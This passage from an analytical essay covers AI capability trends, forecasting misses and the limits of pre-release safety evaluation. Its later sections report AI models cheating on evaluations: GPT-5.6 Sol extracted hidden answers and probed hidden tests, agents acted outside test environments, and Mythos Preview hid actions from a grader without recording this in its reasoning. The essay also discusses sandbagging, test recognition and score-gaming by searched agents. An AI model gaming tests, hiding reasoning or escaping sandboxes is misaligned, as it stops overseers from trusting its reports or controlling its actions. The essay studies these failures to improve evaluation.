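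Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term questions on which they disagreed enough to bet, because both expected fast progress and they disagreed mainly about the last stretch. They settled on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In 2022 Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. But a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold. Progress was faster than Christiano expected but took roughly the form he described, with a slightly worse version coming first.

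### Is human evolution a precedent?

Yudkowsky's main historical example of a sudden change is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, and their brains have a similar basic design, though the human brain is three or four times as large. Yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. He argues that if a fairly small change to a brain could make such a large difference in ability, a fairly small change to an AI system might too.

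Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for short-term survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology. Skills such as science and passing on knowledge were of little use to an ancestor who had almost none of either. When those skills became useful, many easy improvements remained. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems from the start, so they should have left fewer easy improvements behind.

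Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected on different grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's capabilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Pope pointed out that human ability depends on two kinds of learning. Evolution changes genes once a generation, while a brain learns throughout its life. A 25-year generation contains about 800 million seconds, so the brain has vastly more opportunities to learn. But before humans had culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass knowledge on, each generation could start from what the last had learned, and abilities grew far faster than genes could change.

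Pope argued that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Training changes a model's weights directly, the weights keep what the model has learned, and much of the training data is already human culture. The human precedent therefore doesn't support predictions of a sudden leap from ordinary training.

AI systems still lose some of what they learn. An AI agent that spends a day working out how a large program fits together may have to start again the next day, unless it has saved notes or its developer trains on the session. Making AI systems better at sharing what they learn could bring a smaller version of the gain that culture brought to humans. Pope also accepted that takeoff could be fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or choosing their own training data. His objection therefore shows that human evolution is poor evidence about how quickly the loop of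 automated search and retraining would run, but it doesn't show that the loop would be slow.

### AI's record since 2019

METR's time horizon is the longest-running measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used more and longer tasks, found the same rate for the whole period but a doubling time of 131 days, or just over four months, for models since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months, using new and harder tasks.

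Progress clearly became faster than it was before 2024, but the latest drop in doubling time, from four months to 3.6, doesn't show that it is still accelerating. METR's January analysis had already put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days, or about 2.9 months, which is shorter than the November figure. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on METR's new tasks and 165 days on its older ones. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

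Errors in task times affect METR's estimate of the doubling time less than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR estimates how long each task takes from the people who completed it, and treats that time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be steeper than the estimated one.

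This record contains no jump on the scale AI Impacts looked for. Ten years of progress at a doubling time of seven months would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000. One of the largest steps between successive models came in February 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At the old seven-month doubling time, that step would have taken about nine months, so AI Impacts' method would count it as a jump of about six months, or about three months at the post-2023 rate. These estimates are uncertain because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

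Large increases in spending didn't produce very large jumps either, at least up to the middle of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon could reach eight hours by then, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and completing training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found instead that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

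### Forecasters still fell behind

A smooth trend helps people prepare only if they believe it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as were the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

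| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
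| When AI would solve a famous open problem in maths | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people on both tests. He attributes his misses mainly to often forecasting halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the older, slower one. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the fast trend would last, but it continued. He also misread test scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with scores near zero may be only a few steps from solved.

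Most of these misses are therefore evidence of fast progress, not of sudden jumps. Scores on FrontierMath reached the level Todd forecast for 2030 more than three years early, but no single model was three years ahead of the one before it. The solution of a famous open problem in mathematics is the hardest case to explain this way. Hardly anyone saw it coming, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But a problem is either solved or not, so steady improvement in mathematical ability looks like a sudden event here.

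Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a takeoff during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% with data up to July 2026. Todd estimates 70 to 90%, which still makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. The world may be ahead of the scenario in one important respect, as Mowshowitz writes that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

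### Few comparable cases

Ten large, clear jumps are too few to tell us much about what causes such jumps, and AI Impacts studied only two AI cases, chess and image recognition. The trend before AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning, is based on just two years of competition results. Ship size and bridge spans have much longer records, but ships and bridges can't help design their successors, as AI systems might.

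AI's own record is short too. If a jump worth several years of progress had a one in ten chance of happening each year, seven years would still pass without one almost half the time. Having no such jump in the seven years since 2019 is good evidence that they aren't frequent, but weak evidence against occasional ones.

AI Impacts' figures also leave out the first time something becomes possible, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Some of the capabilities that concern safety evaluators also lack an earlier trend. For example, if no model has ever escaped from a secure test environment, there is no record of escapes to compare the first one with, although related skills may have been improving for years.

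### No good scale for capability

Whether a step counts as a jump depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement. Exam marks, unlike degrees Celsius, have the same problem. Somebody who scores six out of ten is probably better at maths than somebody who scores four, but nobody would call them 50% better.

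Two popular charts give different impressions for this reason. Scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index rise in a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve steeply upwards. Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with the vertical axis stretched differently. If every extra hour of time horizon were an equal gain in capability, Claude Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, because it added about seven hours to a total of five. Counting doublings avoids that absurd result, but doublings may not be equal gains in capability either.

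Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data on 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. An ordinary improvement could look like a sudden jump if it happens in the easier range.

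Time horizons and Epoch's index both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis points out that researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the choice of tests could have distorted both measures in the same way.

The tasks are also easier to score than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length AI can handle, based on METR's results, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated task length was 33 times what AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle at Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real-world ability would lag the estimates by only about a year and a half on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world ability is improving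 more slowly than the estimates suggest.

METR has started to test models on less well-defined tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A chart of these abilities would look much flatter than the time-horizon chart until the scores started to rise.

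### Gains that needed more compute

Some past software progress may have depended on rapid growth in compute, which is one reason for caution about the growth model. An influential estimate is that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference altogether.

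Most of the rest seems to have come from improvements that grow with scale. The clearest example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The designs were the same in both comparisons, but the measured gain from the switch more than tripled because the target was more demanding.

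Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They extrapolated this from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, so the exact share is very uncertain.

These results strengthen the case that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make slower progress than the historical trend suggests. Davidson also raises this possibility, though he cites METR's failure to find an upcoming bottleneck at Anthropic as evidence against it.

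The smoothness of the trend may also have depended on compute. A few big ideas produced most of the gains, but their benefits arrived gradually as training runs grew. An equally good idea found today could go straight into a very large training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers gave a gain of about 352 times at the scale of 2023. That equals about four years of growth in training compute at the rate they cite, 4.1-fold a year. As an illustration, a discovery of that size could deliver four years of progress in one model. AI Impacts would not have counted a jump of that size, because its threshold was ten years of progress.

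### Stronger models that outsiders can't see

METR's regular chart covers only public models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company that holds back its best model for six months is using a model with about three times the time horizon shown by the public trend.

Release schedules can also create or hide jumps. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a far better model than anyone else and can release it either all at once or after a hundred small upgrades. The final model is the same, but a chart based on the ranking of public models would show little progress in one case and a large burst in the other. Claude Mythos may be a real example, since it looks like a jump only when compared with Anthropic's other public models.

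A company's own evaluators could therefore see steady progress where everyone else sees a sudden jump. Outside evaluators with access to internal data can reduce this difference, but they can't always tell the public what they saw. Anthropic told METR that it redacted evidence from the October assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

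### When AI does the research

People did the research behind nearly all of the trends above. If AI systems take it over, the historical rate of progress will describe a process that no longer exists, just as centuries of data on scribes could not have shown how many books a printing press would make. The press clearly changed the rate of growth, and AI researchers may do the same.

METR's finding at Anthropic is the first good evidence of such a change. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up mostly from AI labour rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold AI researchers back. It doesn't rule out a shortage later. He also notes that part of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, another change that past trends could not have shown.

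Automation could also weaken Christiano's argument, which depends on many teams trying many things, so that somebody builds the slightly worse version and others learn from it. If one company's AI systems do most of the work, the slightly worse versions will probably still exist, but perhaps only inside that company and only for a few weeks.

### What history still supports

Past progress gives fairly good evidence against a single gigantic leap. Large jumps were uncommon even in the trends where AI Impacts expected to find them, and Claude Opus 4.6 was only months ahead of its trend. A discovery as important as the transformer might be worth about four years of compute growth, far less than a century's worth.

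The historical record is much less reassuring about jumps equal to between a few months and a few years of progress. AI Impacts didn't count jumps of this size, and METR's intervals are too wide for many of them to be detected. AI also advances fast enough for such jumps to be serious. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a jump equal to one year of progress would increase the time horizon about tenfold.

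A steep trend is also more likely than a jump to surprise evaluators, because it has already surprised most forecasters. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 11, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 100. Evaluators who designed their tests around the older, slower trend would be unprepared even if every model fell exactly on the newer, faster one.

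Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version will come first remains the best reason to expect a warning. The warning's usefulness depends on how early it comes and who can test the model. On the November trend, a public model with half the time horizon would typically appear only 3.6 months earlier.

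## How long does safety evaluation take, and what does it show?

Outside testers usually get between three working days and three weeks with an AI model before its release, while METR's assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks. Good testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Finding no dangerous ability is even less reassuring when the system was selected by a search through thousands of candidates.

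### From writing tasks to releasing the model

Safety evaluation starts before the model exists, because someone has to write tasks hard enough to test it. METR published a set of software tasks in January 2026 and a harder set ten months later, though its staff also did a lot of other work in that time.

METR also has to time skilled people on each task, which takes longer as the tasks get longer. Suppose a test needs 40 new tasks of 40 hours each, and three people attempt each one. That is 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. Even with 120 people working at once, it would take a week. Testers can estimate the times instead, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November set includes tasks with estimated times far longer than those in the original set. Estimating is quicker, but any errors carry over into the time horizon.

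Evaluators have no clear point at which to stop trying to draw out a model's best performance, because another prompt or scaffold might always do better. Developers can speed up this work. For example, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold, according to METR (2026).

Running the tests is easier to speed up, since many copies of a model can work at once. But finding rare misbehaviour takes many runs. By the same formula used for independent search attempts, n clean runs give 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in less than about 3/n of runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a company whose staff start 100,000 agent runs a day would still have about ten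 failures daily.

Problems during testing can also delay safety evaluation. OpenAI (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside their test environments during evaluations by two of its outside partners, which stopped the affected tests.

Somebody then has to read what the model did, because a high score may come from cheating and a low one from a broken tool. If a test produces 1,600 transcripts and each takes half an hour to read (both invented figures), one person working full time needs 20 weeks. AI models now do some of this reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR (2026) describes experiments in which an AI monitor's accuracy varied with its strength relative to the agent it was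 watching.

The release decision can come soon after evaluation results. METR gave preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. GPT-5.6 took a little longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company first gave access to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. The model went live on 9 July (Callahan, *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*).

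### How long outside testers get

The periods in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. With an AI model's help, miclchen collected them from testers' reports and from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its tests. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio works on preventing biological attacks.

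| Model and release date | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
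| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times rose until GPT-5 and have been shorter since, but the testers and the risks they looked for also differ. Many developers disclose no times, so these times may not be typical. Outside testing of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, seems to have run for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, although individual testers may have had much less time.

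Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long, though METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists nine outside testers for one developer, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks.

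A week can be enough to evaluate a model if the testers have their tests ready and the model resembles the last one, but it is much too short if the model does something new. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later, with the release set for 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. A jump in capabilities would put other testers in the same position.

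Testers often work on a version that the developer is still changing. For instance, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. Starting early gives testers more time, but makes their results less certain to apply to the finished model.

### One day before internal use

Developers can deploy a model internally long before release, which lets it start helping to build its successor. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, as hugobowne notes in *Section 1* of a summary of the model's system card.

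Staff from several teams ran about a dozen assessments at once to look for misalignment, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the review missed the most concerning behaviours, according to hugobowne in *Section 4a*, another part of the summary. A day is long enough to notice a model that misbehaves often, but not one that misbehaves rarely or only during long projects.

Anthropic later decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because the model's capabilities had increased so much. The main worry was that outsiders would use it for cyberattacks, a risk that is lower when only the company's staff can use it. But a misaligned model can also do harm inside a company, which may have given it access to valuable systems.

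### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a little over eleven weeks, and METR published it a week later. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

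METR did not test the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out, and had not asked to. It concluded that progress in the company's research had roughly doubled in speed, but it would have needed separate tests to find out whether an unreleased model can break into a hardened network or would deceive its users.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data and decide what METR published about non-public information. It redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

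Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR is under some pressure. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosing these facts makes METR more credible.

### What a finished evaluation claims

A safety evaluation usually ends in a judgement about risk, based only partly on test results. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the safeguards it had used for the previous model. It rated the risk from automated AI research as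 low, partly because it considered the model much less capable than its own researchers.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the section on automated research and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. According to METR, much of the evidence was also private, including the results of internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

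METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports, after three months of ordinary use, that the model had automated any key field. Evaluators can't count on having such evidence before release, and a model that is used only inside a company never builds up a public record.

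### When the tests run out

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. If one model scores 97% and the next 98%, the second could be slightly or enormously better. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. A user of the forum LessWrong, wunan, quoted a post complaining that all the tests of AI research ability in an Anthropic system card were close to saturation, so they gave little evidence against an imminent and dramatic speed-up.

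Test saturation most weakens the argument that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. While the model fails most of the tests, its developer can cite those failures as evidence. Once the model passes them, the developer needs harder tests or a different argument, such as one based on safeguards.

Tests with long tasks have the opposite problem, because few such tasks exist and each provides little information. If a model completes five of ten tasks of a given length, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 19% to 81%. This is partly why METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

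Cheating can widen the range further. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, which equals 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

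Excluding the cheating attempts altogether removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. The evaluation showed something important about the model's propensity to cheat, but not whether the model could do two days of honest work or two weeks.

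### Why failure doesn't set a limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task under controlled conditions has the ability to do it, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, better tools or more time.

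One example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of software flaw. The model first succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A company that had treated 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

The 3/n rule doesn't solve this problem. Three hundred failures in a row show that a model rarely succeeds in the setup tested, but not how it would do in a better one.

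The danger from this gap depends on who might use the hidden ability. If the threat is misuse by people, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, if testers have tools that attackers lack and nobody steals the weights. They think testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile government. If the threat is a misaligned model acting for itself, testers would need to find abilities that the model might use better than any person could.

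Developers also rely on milder versions of dangerous abilities as early warnings, assuming that these will appear first and leave time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this can fail if the dangerous version follows before the next scheduled test, or if both versions appear together. A single improvement in scaffolds or training could bring out both at once. Christiano's argument for smooth progress suggests that this is less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

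In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that drawing out a model's abilities might become easier as developers trained models to work as agents. The evidence since then is mixed at best, because in 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

Testers have also started to use evidence other than scores. For GPT-5, METR combined its tests with a review of the model's reasoning and with OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. This is better evidence that a model isn't hiding much, if its reasoning is honest and the company's answers are complete.

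Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove an upper limit on what a model can do. But if a model still fails one-hour tasks after skilled testers have spent months seriously trying to get it to succeed, it is very unlikely to manage a month-long project. This inference is safe because a month-long project is so much longer than the tasks the model fails, and it becomes less safe as models complete longer tasks.

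### When the model recognises the test

All this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. A model could do badly on purpose to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when it detects a test. Retraining the model on examples of the task can bring out a hidden ability, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but evaluators would have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

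A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive the testers. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Many of the tests are visibly artificial, so an honest model could notice too. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that if a model can both recognise tests and deceive people, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence, because a deceptive model would also behave well.

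A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what the model is doing. During one training episode, Mythos Preview worked out how to hide its actions from an automatic grader without writing this down in its scratchpad, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal activity. Apollo Research therefore argues that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's internals. Testing with that access takes more time and expertise than running a set of tasks, and it requires more trust between the company and the tester.

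By September 2026, OpenAI's standard testing covered whether models can tell they are being tested. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on how the model reasons about being tested during evaluations and during training. Another section covers predicting misbehaviour by simulating real internal use, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from actual use.

### Why searched systems are harder to assess

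Some products of automated search are easy to check. Mathematicians can verify AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices line by line, and engineers can read the short formula it found for Google's data centres. Systems that can do many things, such as an agent with an evolved scaffold or a model trained by an evolved recipe, are harder to check. Engineers who add a feature by hand can usually tell a tester what it is for, but a search keeps a change because it raised the score, and the change may have other effects that nobody intended or noticed.

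In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended search creates a tension between control and creativity, because tight restrictions make the results more predictable but can also rule out the discoveries people wanted. Clune and Lehman had helped collect examples of surprising results from search. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, and the creatures grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. A tester who had prepared only to measure how well they walked would have needed a different test.

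*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that systems that keep generating new solutions are hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control. They are also hard to evaluate because test results apply only to the version tested. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold every few hours may change many times during a one-week test.

Automated search can also favor candidates that exploit flaws in how they are scored. For example, one of the self-improving agents that Zhang and colleagues built gamed its scorer. The same can happen with safety tests if their results determine which candidates the search keeps.

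Suppose one candidate in 100 has a dangerous flaw that also raises its score, and a safety test catches 95% of flawed candidates and passes all the sound ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the risk grows with the number of candidates. A developer who builds a single system has a 0.05% chance of ending up with a flaw the test missed. A search that tries 100 candidates and keeps the highest scorer that passes has about a 5% chance. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is over 99%, because about five flawed ones pass the test and outscore all the sound ones.

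The test is equally accurate in all three cases, so a tester can't interpret a pass without knowing how many candidates the search tried. The calculation assumes that the flaw raises the score, as cheating often does. If the flaw had no effect on the score, the winner would be no more likely to have it than any other candidate that passed.

Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the safety test out of the search and using it only on the winning candidate, where it would catch a flaw 95% of the time. But they lose this protection if they respond to each failure by testing the next-best candidate until one passes, because with enough candidates, one with an undetected flaw will eventually pass.

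## How much capability could arrive before it is checked?

At the latest measured pace, the time horizon of the best public AI models grows about 1.6-fold during an eleven-week evaluation. At a hypothetical ten times that pace, it would grow about 130-fold. The gap between actual and evaluated capability also depends on whether the developer waits for the evaluation's result before using a system to build the next one. Better scaffolds can widen the gap without a new training run, as can internal use without a public release.

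### Growth during an evaluation

If capability doubles every D months and an evaluation takes T months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the evaluation is finished. Kinniment and colleagues put D at 3.6 months for time horizons. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about 2.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.6. A six-month evaluation would give a factor of 3.2.

Outside tests of a single model are usually much shorter, so the table also covers shorter periods. The 113-day row uses the lag of METR's review of Anthropic's July models.

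| Time until the result | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ten times as fast as that (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.003 times | 1.006 times | 1.07 times |
| 3 weeks | 1.07 times | 1.1 times | 3.8 times |
| 11 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 130 times |
| 113 days | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 1,300 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 100,000 times |

Nobody has observed growth like that in the last column. The column applies the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculated for software quality to time horizons, which may not speed up by the same amount. The numbers are so large because a tenfold pace raises each factor to the tenth power. To keep the growth at 1.6 times, evaluators would have to finish in less than eight days.

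At today's pace, the result depends little on the exact doubling time. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which gives a factor of 1.5 over eleven weeks instead of 1.6. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%, which would affect the result even less.

The formula assumes a steady pace, so it underestimates the improvement if progress speeds up during the evaluation. Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, an eleven-week evaluation that began 14 months after full automation would miss a six- or sevenfold improvement in software quality, compared with four- or fivefold if the doubling time were fixed.

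### What a longer time horizon means

A system with 130 times the time horizon is not 130 times as dangerous. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explains that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Some tasks are also worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, rather than half the time.

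Models' abilities also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Growth in software time horizons is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at, for example, guiding someone through laboratory work.

The 130-fold figure corresponds to just over two years of progress at today's pace, which would arrive in eleven weeks at ten times that pace. Relying on tests from before those eleven weeks would be like relying in December 2026 on tests of a model from late 2024. The gap would be somewhat larger, because progress over those two years was slower on average than it is now. For comparison, at the 1.9-fold speed-up in Bot Mutiny's account, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered about 21 weeks of progress at the older rate.

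Even a small increase in capability can matter if it takes a model past a threshold. Suppose a model under evaluation has a time horizon of 25 hours, and a particular cyberattack would take a skilled person 35 hours (both figures are invented). A 1.6-fold increase would give the newest model a time horizon of 40 hours, so it would probably succeed at the attack more often than not, while the model under evaluation would usually fail. Most other dangerous tasks would remain either easily achievable or far too hard for both models.

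At today's pace, imprecise measurement may be a bigger problem than delay. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but 1.6-fold growth is still small compared with that uncertainty.

### Should the next system wait?

A developer can wait until a system's evaluation is complete before using that system to help build its successor. Alternatively, the developer can start using each new system for this work immediately and evaluate it at the same time.

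As an invented example, suppose each generation takes a month to build and is 1.5 times as capable as the last, which is about twice as fast as the current trend. An evaluation takes 2.5 months. If a gate delays each new generation until the previous one has been evaluated, the newest system is never more than 1.5 times as capable as the last one evaluated. Without a gate, capability grows by a factor of 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8, before each result arrives.

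The gate is expensive. Each generation now takes 3.5 months instead of one, so a year brings three generations and a gain of 3.4 times. A developer that doesn't wait gets through twelve generations and gains about 130 times. (The match with the earlier 130 is a coincidence.)

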